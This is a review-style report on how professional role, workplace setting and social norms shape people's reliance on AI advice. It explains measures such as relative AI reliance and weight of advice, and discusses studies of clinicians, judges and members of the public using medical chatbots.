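# How professional role, setting and social norms change people's reliance on AI advice, and how to model it

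## What trust, reliance and context mean

Reliance on AI advice means acting on a recommendation from an AI system. Psychologists and computer scientists study when people follow or ignore such advice, and whether they choose well. The answers depend partly on the quality of the advice and the person's ability, but also on the person's professional role at the time, the setting, and what the people around them expect.

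People receive AI advice in very different situations. A radiologist reads a chest scan in a hospital and sees nothing wrong, but her AI tool then flags a small area as a possible tumour. She has years of training, a queue of other scans and a colleague down the corridor, and she signs the report. A man at home has had a headache for three days and asks the assistant on his phone whether he should see a doctor. It replies that the headache is probably due to tension. He has no medical training, nobody will check what he does next, and he is the one who suffers if the answer is wrong.

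### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that someone else or a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour. A radiologist relies on an AI tool's flag if she acts on it, whatever she feels about the tool. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) points out that philosophers and psychologists agree that trust belongs to the person who trusts, and trustworthiness to whatever that person trusts.

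Any of these can occur without the others. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because of a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on its score, either because there is no alternative or to hand off some of the responsibility. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants but use them anyway.

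Trust without reliance is just as common. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. The radiologist may think highly of her tool and still overrule it on one scan because she recognises an old scar.

A system's actual quality is separate from how much people trust it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use both cases to argue that people can trust a machine more or less than its capabilities justify.

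The gap between attitude and behaviour also appears in data. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and intention correlated at r = 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in following, so a hospital that surveys its radiologists about trust learns rather little about what they do with the AI's flags. Some of the remaining variation is surely measurement noise, so context can't explain all of it.

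Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust software, because trust involves the possibility of betrayal and a program cannot betray anyone. Others have adapted theories of trust to fit AI. The dispute does not extend to reliance, so there is good reason to measure behaviour directly.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice. The man overrelies if he stays at home because of the assistant's answer and his headache is an early sign of something serious. Underreliance is rejecting advice that would have helped. The radiologist underrelies if she dismisses the flagged area and it is a tumour.

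Counting how often people agree with an AI does not reveal any of this. When the radiologist and the tool reach the same reading independently, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record a first decision, then show the advice, then record a final decision. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ:

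| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Let $A$ be the number of cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, and $a$ the number of those in which the person switched to the AI. Let $B$ be the number of cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, and $b$ the number of those in which the person kept their own answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are then

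$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{a}{A}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{b}{B}.$$

Take some invented numbers. A radiologist reads 200 scans. On 20 of them she is first wrong and the tool right, and she switches on 12, so her RAIR is 12/20 = 0.6. On 10 she is first right and the tool wrong, and she holds firm on 9, so her RSR is 9/10 = 0.9. If she leaves the other 170 readings alone, the advice has corrected 12 readings and spoiled 1. In general the net gain is

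$$\text{RAIR} \times A - (1 - \text{RSR}) \times B,$$

which here is 12 − 1 = 11 scans.

Now suppose 200 people ask a phone assistant about a headache. Eighty start with a wrong answer when the assistant is right, and 72 of them switch to its answer (RAIR 0.9). Twenty start with the right answer when the assistant is wrong, and only 6 keep it (RSR 0.3). They are far worse than the radiologist at resisting bad advice, but they gain a net 72 − 14 = 58 correct decisions because so many of them started out wrong when the assistant was right. Whether a pair of scores is good or bad depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

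The two ratios also need reading together, because someone who always follows the AI scores a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and someone who never listens scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations of the advice, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, meaning that people switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. That looks more like general stubbornness than discernment, though the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the interface highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely moved, so participants were distinguishing slightly between right and wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues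 (2025) observe that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 instead used an older scheme, which counts every case and considers only whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. If the radiologist misses a tumour, the tool misses it too, and she sticks to her reading, the case counts as overreliance under the older scheme. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because the tool changed nothing. Anyone comparing rates of overreliance across experiments therefore needs to know which scheme each one used. The choice of participants matters too, because 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, who are more like the man with his phone than the radiologist and usually have less at stake than either.

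Some advice is a number, and then a person can move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice (WOA) measures how far:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

Suppose the man puts the chance that he needs a doctor at 40%, the assistant puts it at 60%, and he settles on 50%. His weight of advice is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals his first estimate, and it doesn't show whether he was wise to move toward the advice, only how far he moved.

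### Findings that seem to conflict

Three well-known patterns from older research are hard to reconcile. One is automation bias, people's tendency to go along with an automated system, even when it is wrong, because they assume its judgment is better than theirs. It is a common explanation for overreliance.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's advice, or judge it inferior, when following it would have improved their decisions. It is a common explanation for underreliance.

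Algorithm appreciation is people's tendency to give advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Unlike automation bias, it isn't necessarily an error, because the algorithm may well be the better adviser.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because overreliance means following wrong advice and underreliance means rejecting right advice. One group can do plenty of both, as the participants in the hotel-review experiment did. Much of the remaining conflict has to do with who was deciding and what they were deciding. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely less when a right answer matters a lot to them, as when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are labelling the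 mood of a tweet. Whether people trust algorithms too much or too little therefore has no general answer, and the question is not well formed unless an experiment specifies the role and the stakes.

### Sociotechnical systems

The idea that a technology's effects depend on the social arrangements around it is much older than AI. A sociotechnical system is a set of people and technology that work together and shape each other, so studying either alone is misleading.

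The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a social research body in London, was studying new working practices in industry. One of its trainees, Ken Bamforth, was a former miner who noticed an unusual way of working on a visit to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that he and Bamforth found small groups of men in the new Haighmoor seam who swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Absenteeism was low, accidents were rare and output was high. In the rest of the pit, where each man had a single task and supervisors coordinated the work, the industry's usual troubles continued.

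In a 1951 article, Trist and Bamforth examined how those troubles arose. Under the older "hand-got" method, a small team dug out a short coal face and did every task itself. The mechanised "longwall" method spread men along a much longer face and over three shifts, so no team saw the whole job. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast guide to the article, the machinery made the work more efficient but broke up the miners' social bonds, and low morale, infighting and blame followed.

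This was fieldwork, not a controlled trial, and the social arrangements were not the only difference. The Haighmoor seam also had better roof control, which made the shorter faces possible. But the case shows that the machinery did not fully determine how the work was organised, because the men and managers could have extended the usual organisation to the new seam and decided not to.

Eckhardt and colleagues apply the idea to AI advice and divide the system into the user, the AI, the interaction between them and the surrounding environment. If a hospital buys a more accurate tool, it changes the AI. If it also asks radiologists to justify in writing every flag they dismiss, it changes the environment, and that alone may shift reliance.

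### Two accounts of context

According to Lee and See, information about a system shapes people's beliefs about it, those beliefs shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on the system, which they act on if circumstances allow. Context affects several of these steps. Individual context includes a person's general readiness to trust and their history with the system. Organisational context includes reputation, gossip and formal roles. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the title. Cultural context consists of shared norms and expectations.

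Lee and See also describe three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's real capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A radiologist who trusts her tool on lung nodules but not on rib fractures has specific trust. The man with the headache probably has one general opinion of his assistant, formed by asking it about recipes and train times. Lee and See conceded that very little research had tested these contextual influences on trust in automation, so their account is better read as a guide to what to investigate.

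Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as workload, task difficulty and the freedom to decide, and on internal ones, such as mood, attention and expertise. Learned trust comes from experience. Part of it forms before the first use, from reputation or similar products, and part changes during use. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considered the model the most detailed framework for explaining why trust might differ between fields of use. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) apply it to hospitals in *Trust in Clinical AI*.

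The radiologist's trust on a given morning might combine a cautious temperament (dispositional), a long queue (situational) and last month's false alarms (learned). Hoff and Bashir's model helps sort these influences, but its layers do not match Lee and See's. Lee and See treat culture as a separate level, while Hoff and Bashir include it in disposition. Hoff and Bashir also class professional expertise as an internal feature of the situation, although a radiologist keeps her expertise from one situation to the next.

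A bigger difficulty is that both accounts are about trust, but context can change reliance without changing trust. Lee and See allow for this when they mention time pressure and effort. The judge who relies on a score to share the blame is a social example. Other people can also shape trust more than the technology does. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) concluded this in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* after interviewing seven people who work on AI systems and seven people subject to AI-assisted decisions. The sample was small and drawn partly from friends and colleagues, but the finding fits what Trist saw underground.

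### Role, setting, norm and culture

Context is everything outside the AI's output and the individual's own abilities that changes reliance. It has four parts.

A role is a socially recognised position, such as nurse, judge or patient, with its own expertise, authority, duties and identity. A person can change roles within a day. A radiologist who asks an AI on her phone about her own headache in the evening is a patient, with a doctor's knowledge but none of the duties she had at work.

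The setting is the place and workflow in which advice arrives. It includes the stakes, the time available, the kind of question and any other checks, such as a second reader, who is available in the hospital but not at home. The setting also determines how easy it is to verify an AI answer, which means checking it against another source before acting on it.

Norms are a person's beliefs about their group. A descriptive norm is a belief about what others do, such as "most of my colleagues look at the AI's flags first." An injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve of, such as "a good radiologist reads the scan herself before she looks at the flags." The two can conflict within the same department, and either belief can change what people do even if it is false.

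Culture is the wider set of expectations that people share through upbringing, schooling and language, and carry from one role or setting to another. Lee and See use the word more broadly, applying it to groups of workers such as pilots as well as to nations. This report treats a profession's habits as part of role and norms, so we can ask whether radiologists in two countries differ, and whether they differ more or less than a radiologist and a patient in the same town.

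## How professional role changes the use of AI advice

The common claim that experts rely less on AI than other people do is hard to test, because experts usually differ from lay people in more than knowledge. A radiologist knows far more about chest scans than a lay person knows about headaches, but she also has the power to overrule her tool, owes care to a patient, and thinks of herself as someone who reads scans for a living. Any of these differences could change how she responds when the AI flags a scan.

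### Expertise, authority, duty and identity

Expertise, meaning skill at the task itself, gives a person her own opinion to compare with the advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Orson Xu argues that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion. German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described working much like Xu's clinician. They worked out a diagnosis and then asked a language model what they had missed. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Expertise should therefore make wrong advice easier to resist. It could also make right advice easier to accept, since a radiologist can recognise a nodule once the tool has pointed to it.

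Authority, the right to make the decision, can lower reliance on AI advice by making the advice easier to reject. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI's flag can dismiss it. A nurse who disagrees with a recommended treatment may have to persuade a doctor first, so going along with it is less trouble. But authority can also raise reliance, because someone who doesn't need permission can act on a good suggestion immediately.

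Duty is what a person owes to those who bear the consequences. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Apart from legal liability, this kind of duty could make a doctor check advice more carefully, or keep to the judgment she can explain to her patient. It could also make her follow a warning she doubts, because ignoring it would be terrible if it were right. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 professionals. They welcomed AI for screening patients and flagging risks, but wanted it to support their judgment rather than replace it, and their trust depended on clear accountability.

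Identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from their profession. In 2026, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors. They said such talk diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). A doctor who feels that way may discount AI advice to defend her standing, while one who thinks a good doctor uses the newest tools may give it more weight.

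RAIR and RSR offer a rough way to tell whether skill explains someone's reliance on AI advice. Someone who can tell good advice from bad should have a high RSR without a low RAIR, whereas pride, caution or habit would raise RSR and lower RAIR together. The test is imperfect because the mistakes an expert makes before seeing the advice are probably on hard cases, where even excellent advice may fail to convince her.

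### Dermatologists and skin lesions

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both ratios in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. They recruited participants mostly through a single email to a German professional association's members. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the AI's answer appeared on the same kind of scale, and the dermatologist could change their rating.

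The participants knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images, which they picked at random, and they revealed which ones only at the end. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of the scale and outside a middle band from 41 to 60. The experiment produced 5,352 decisions:

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
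|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of these, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.04%. They kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. Their overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% after they saw the AI's advice. They would have scored 79% if they had followed the AI every time.

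Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, because they moved their sliders further towards right advice. The difference was tiny, though (Cohen's d = 0.1, where 0.2 already counts as small), and the two ratios show the opposite pattern. The dermatologists switched to the right answer 10.0% of the time when they were first wrong and the AI was right, but gave up the right answer 14.4% of the time when they were first right and the AI was wrong. The scoring may explain some of this. A dermatologist who correctly puts a malignant lesion at 65 and drifts down to 58 has lost a right answer, while one who wrongly puts it at 35 has to move past 60 to gain one. Even allowing for that, the pattern looks much more like giving advice little weight than like picking out the good advice.

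More experienced dermatologists were more confident and trusted the AI less. They adopted correct advice less often and kept their own correct answers more often. The effects of experience through trust were small, about 0.001 per year on a scale from 0 to 1. Years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy before or after the advice, so greater skill at reading these images does not explain why senior dermatologists discounted the AI more.

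### Why the comparison with art does not settle it

Two of the same researchers, Küper and Krämer, had earlier asked a general audience to assign pictures to art periods with the help of an AI. The dermatologists had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR than that audience, and reported less trust in the AI. Küper and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect the dermatologists' expertise, the greater risk in medical decisions, and a general tendency among dermatologists to trust the AI less.

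The comparison cannot separate the effects of the people, the task and the stakes, because all three changed together. Dermatologists might follow an AI's advice about paintings as readily as anyone else, and lay people might be far more careful with a photograph of a mole than with a painting. The stakes are also unclear, because no patient's care depended on the web experiment. Any sense of duty must have come from the dermatologists' habits and imagination.

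A cleaner design would have both dermatologists and lay people judge lesions and paintings. If dermatologists followed AI advice less than lay people only when judging lesions, the cause would be their knowledge of skin or how seriously they take a possible cancer. If they also followed it less when judging paintings, the cause would be a more general tendency. Telling half of each group that their answers about lesions would go to a real patient would then help to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of stakes.

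*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) roughly covers one of the missing groups. It tested how well 623 lay people could tell melanomas from ordinary moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right on 10. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence became 8.6 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 14.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. For the dermatologists, the changes were 3 and 7 points. Lay people's accuracy changed two to three times as much on a similar question, so the difference between skin and art can't be the whole explanation. This ratio is only rough, because the images and answer scales differed between the two experiments. When a language model also explained the prediction in words, the changes in lay people's accuracy grew to 13.4 and 21.1 points.

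Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, and the results count against the idea that doctors as such rely less on AI. The doctors had to name a skin disease from a photograph, typing in up to three diagnoses. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time unaided and 21.5 percentage points more often with the AI, a gain they could hardly have made without taking many of its suggestions. They relied heavily on advice about a subject they found very hard, despite their medical degrees, duty to patients and professional identity.

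The same doctors seemed to resist the AI's mistakes, even when a language model's explanation supported those mistakes. That fits Xu's account of clinicians who check advice against their own diagnosis, but part of the difference from lay people is surely that the doctors had little accuracy to lose. They were right about one time in nine, whereas the lay people started at 69.7%. Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing the two studies directly. Comparing people on the same task gives better evidence that skill matters. Zewe reports that the users who deferred most to the AI were those who performed worst without it.

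### Different training, same X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an experiment from before the spread of language models, comes closer to isolating expertise because all the participants were doctors and read the same images. They were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays, which came with a short case description and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

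Radiologists were about 40% more accurate when the advice was correct than when it was wrong, and the other, less expert doctors were about 38% more accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. The less expert doctors did not rate it lower.

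Expertise did help doctors resist wrong advice. Among the less expert doctors, 41.7% gave a wrong diagnosis on both of the X-rays with inaccurate advice, compared with 27.5% of radiologists. Meanwhile, 28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the less expert doctors rejected the wrong advice both times. These figures overstate the effect of the advice, since nobody recorded the doctors' diagnoses before they saw it, and some doctors, especially the less expert ones, would have missed the problem anyway. Two cases per doctor is also very few. Still, more than a quarter of the radiologists were wrong both times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts ignore advice.

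Gaube and colleagues also measured how strongly the doctors identified with their profession, a rare direct test of identity. Radiologists who identified more strongly made slightly better diagnoses (p = 0.042), but identification did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. In the follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the less expert doctors were the ones who gained from correct advice with an explanation, because they had more room to improve.

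Five years later, doctors still seem to care little whether advice is labelled as coming from AI or a human. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, who teach the specialty as well as practise it. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This does not necessarily show that attitudes have changed since 2021, when radiologists rated AI advice lower. A doctor of internal medicine who asks for a specialist's opinion is in the position of Gaube's less expert group, which did not rate AI advice lower either.

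Treating AI and human advice alike does not protect people when both are wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial with 44 physicians in Lahore, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each physician worked through six written cases. Those who could consult accurate AI suggestions throughout averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose AI suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. The paper also describes a larger American study in which systematically biased AI predictions cut the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points.

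### Nurses and physicians

Nurses and physicians often look after the same patient with different authority, so comparing them should show how authority affects the use of AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, and in 11 cases the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether the AI had been right.

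They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%), counting 50 responses that ran out of time as rejections. Although they accepted half of the wrong recommendations, they trusted them about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale.

The pilot provides almost no evidence about how nurses and physicians differ. Physicians' trust was 0.24 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 1.03, and the sign of the difference flipped between the two sets of cases. Nine physicians are far too few to measure the difference, but a larger sample would not fix the other problem, which is that everyone in the experiment had the same two options, accept or reject. At work, a nurse who doubts a diagnosis would usually have to take it up with a physician. The design therefore removed the difference in authority that makes the comparison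 interesting. An experiment could restore it by letting some nurses reject the advice outright and requiring others to raise their objection with a physician.

The pilot's one hint about expertise is that participants with more than ten years of experience differed more than the others in how they rated their trust in right and wrong recommendations, favoring the right ones. Choudhury and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis to test, because it comes from an exploratory model with many interactions and concerns trust rather than what people accepted. If the finding held up, it would be good news, because the senior dermatologists had shown only more reserve.

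### Forecasters and judges

Experienced professionals outside medicine also discount AI advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. This preference faded among national security professionals who made forecasts regularly, and they gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. Their forecasts were less accurate as a result, which suggests that their expertise did not justify discounting the advice.

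Expertise does not always have this effect. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, lay people choosing between AI and human advice on ethical dilemmas picked the AI's 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for MBA students. Only the lay people's preference differed significantly from an even split, but the expert group was too small to rule out a clear preference in either direction. Choosing an adviser is also very different from acting on the advice.

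Judges have far more authority than nurses or forecasters. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined American courts that gave judges scores estimating convicted defendants' risk of reoffending. In response, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

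Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, because a nineteen-year-old seems less to blame for what he did. A judge can fully accept that he is likely to reoffend and still give him a shorter sentence. The score estimates only risk, but the judge must also weigh blame. The judge's role therefore changes which decisions are right and how much reliance on the tool is appropriate. Simply counting rejected scores would make these judges appear to underrely on the tool, and a RAIR calculated from reoffending alone would count sentences they shortened because of youth as mistakes.

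Bail decisions are closer to pure prediction, since the judge has to decide whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them overrode it no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These are estimates because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. All the judges had the same authority to override, so authority cannot explain the difference in their results.

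### What skill explains and what it leaves over

Skill at the task is a good explanation for resistance to wrong advice. The radiologists and the best bail judges both resisted it more than people with much the same authority and duties. If skill is the cause, professionals should lose this resistance outside their field. The behavior of the primary care doctors, who took so much advice about skin diseases, is consistent with this.

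Skill is a poor explanation for rejecting correct advice, because the senior dermatologists and the national security forecasters discounted help that would have made them more accurate. The cause may be confidence, professional pride or the habit of deciding alone. However, Gaube's measure of identity did not predict who followed wrong advice, and nobody in that experiment had a chance to reject correct advice after making a first diagnosis. The claim that experts rely less on AI therefore covers both rejecting wrong advice, which is a strength, and rejecting correct advice, which is a weakness.

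The effect of duty is clearest in the sentencing courts, where judges had a reason to depart from the score that was unrelated to predicting reoffending. The effect of authority is still mostly unknown, because none of these experiments gave people with the same knowledge different powers to act on it.

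## Workplace tools and personal assistants

A radiologist who asks her phone about her own headache is in a different role and setting than at work. Six features of a setting could each affect how readily she acts on the AI's advice.

The stakes are what someone could lose if the decision is wrong. The time available limits how much the person deciding can think or check first. Other checks are people or procedures that could catch a mistake, such as a second reader. Advice can arrive unasked, like a flag on a scan, or on request, like the answer to a typed question. The kind of question matters because people may think an AI knows a lot about drug doses and little about family quarrels. The AI may only advise, or it may act, for example by booking a doctor's appointment instead of suggesting one.

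The effect of any one feature is hard to predict. High stakes, such as a doctor's duty to her patient, could make her check the advice more or obey a doubtful warning. Time pressure could make her accept the answer she is given or dismiss the alert unread. The features also tend to change together. When a patient is in danger, the stakes are usually higher, there is less time and more colleagues are in the room.

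### Trust on the ward and in intensive care

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, whether they would trust an AI's recommendations for four kinds of patient. The clinicians included nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and most worked in intensive care or emergency departments. 75% said they would trust the AI for a stable patient on an ordinary ward, compared with 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

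Each clinician answered about all four patients, so differences between clinicians in training or authority cannot explain the drop. This makes the survey better evidence about the effect of setting than a comparison of, say, intensive care nurses with family doctors.

Darla and colleagues describe trust as decreasing with the severity of the patient's condition, but the numbers look more like a single drop between stable and unstable patients. Trust did not differ significantly among the three unstable cases. All three involved a condition that could change quickly, which raises the stakes, shortens the time for a decision and makes prediction harder. The survey cannot separate the effects of these three factors. To separate time pressure from severity, a follow-up could describe a stable patient who needs a decision within two minutes and a critically ill one whose doctor has an hour to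 think.

Severity is probably not the whole explanation. Five of the clinicians also talked through the treatment of a man in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He was critically ill throughout, but they were sceptical of AI advice on his first fluids and antibiotics, which follow a standard protocol, and more open to it on harder choices later, such as which drug to use to raise his blood pressure. Doctors may see little use for advice on a step they already know, though five people are too few to show this.

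All of this concerns trust in imagined cases, not reliance, and only 22 of the 57 had ever used AI in clinical practice.

The researchers also showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and 10 preferred a version that let them opt in to the suggestion over one that made them opt out. The versions also differed in wording, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the clinicians may have had other reasons for their choice. But a preference for opting in fits the wider survey, in which clinicians rated the importance of avoiding disruption to their work at 4.47 out of 5, slightly above good patient outcomes at 4.35.

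However, a serious drawback of advice on request is that a radiologist who sees nothing wrong with a scan has no reason to ask for a second opinion. A flag she didn't ask for is most useful in that case, but she must also deal with all the flags she didn't need.

### When a tool does not fit the work

Interruptions are only one way in which a tool can clash with a workplace. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, identify 11. They spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation that was introducing a tool to help prevent falls among older people. They then reviewed 22 long-running studies of similar tools and held workshops with 15 practitioners. Their examples come from all three sources:

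| Stage | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | A hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was installing a warning system that used the results |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Staff photographed patients' eyes in rooms that were too bright for the screening tool |
| | Data restrictions | An Indian health programme wanted to find people excluded because of caste without recording their caste |
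| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff can see how a patient looks, and the tool cannot |
| | Mismatched objectives | A tool predicts long-term risk to a child, but the case worker needs to know about today |
| | Decision point disconnect | Overworked nurses had no time to print the tool's reports, so doctors rarely saw them |
| Acting on it | Insufficient causal information | Staff treated factors that predicted a need for care as things they could change |
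| | Value conflicts | A tool for eye doctors started a dispute about their right to disagree with it |
| Throughout | Disrupted workflows | A sepsis tool removed the need for staff to discuss a diagnosis face to face |
| | Limited understanding | Radiologists had too little information to make sense of predictions they disagreed with |
| | Additional labour | Care workers had to collect and enter extra data |

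Reinmund and colleagues argue that such problems come from designers who misunderstand the workplace, from the limits of the technology, and from users. Earlier accounts blamed only one of the first two. The researchers describe three ways the problems arise. In "determining design", people with authority decide what the tool will do, often far from where staff will use it. In "grappling with constraints", the technology is too rigid for the variety of real cases. In "deviating from scripts", staff adapt the tool to their own work, or work around it, in ways its designers did not plan.

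The first path can lead a worker to reject a recommendation when the tool's objective differs from hers. Suppose the managers of a child welfare agency want to reduce long-term costs, so they commission a tool that predicts whether a family will be referred again within two years. A case worker has to decide this afternoon whether a child is safe at home. The tool gives the child's family a low score because they have no history of referrals, but she visits and finds a toddler alone in the flat, so she ignores the score and acts. The next family has a high score, but she ignores it too because the child is staying safely with a grandmother.

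The agency's records now show a case worker who keeps overriding the AI. Her managers might send her on a course about trusting it, even though its advice has been addressing a different question from hers. The judges who gave young defendants shorter sentences had a similar reason to depart from their risk scores.

The framework is a good checklist, but it does not show how common each problem is or how much each one changes reliance. It is also much better at explaining why people don't use a tool than why they follow it too readily. Bad data can also cause overreliance if nobody notices that a blood test has changed and staff keep following scores that are now wrong.

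### The public and medical chatbots

The man with the headache types a question and reads the answer, with no manager and no reports to print. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants read medical scenarios written as if the symptoms were their own. They had to choose the right kind of care, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

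Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

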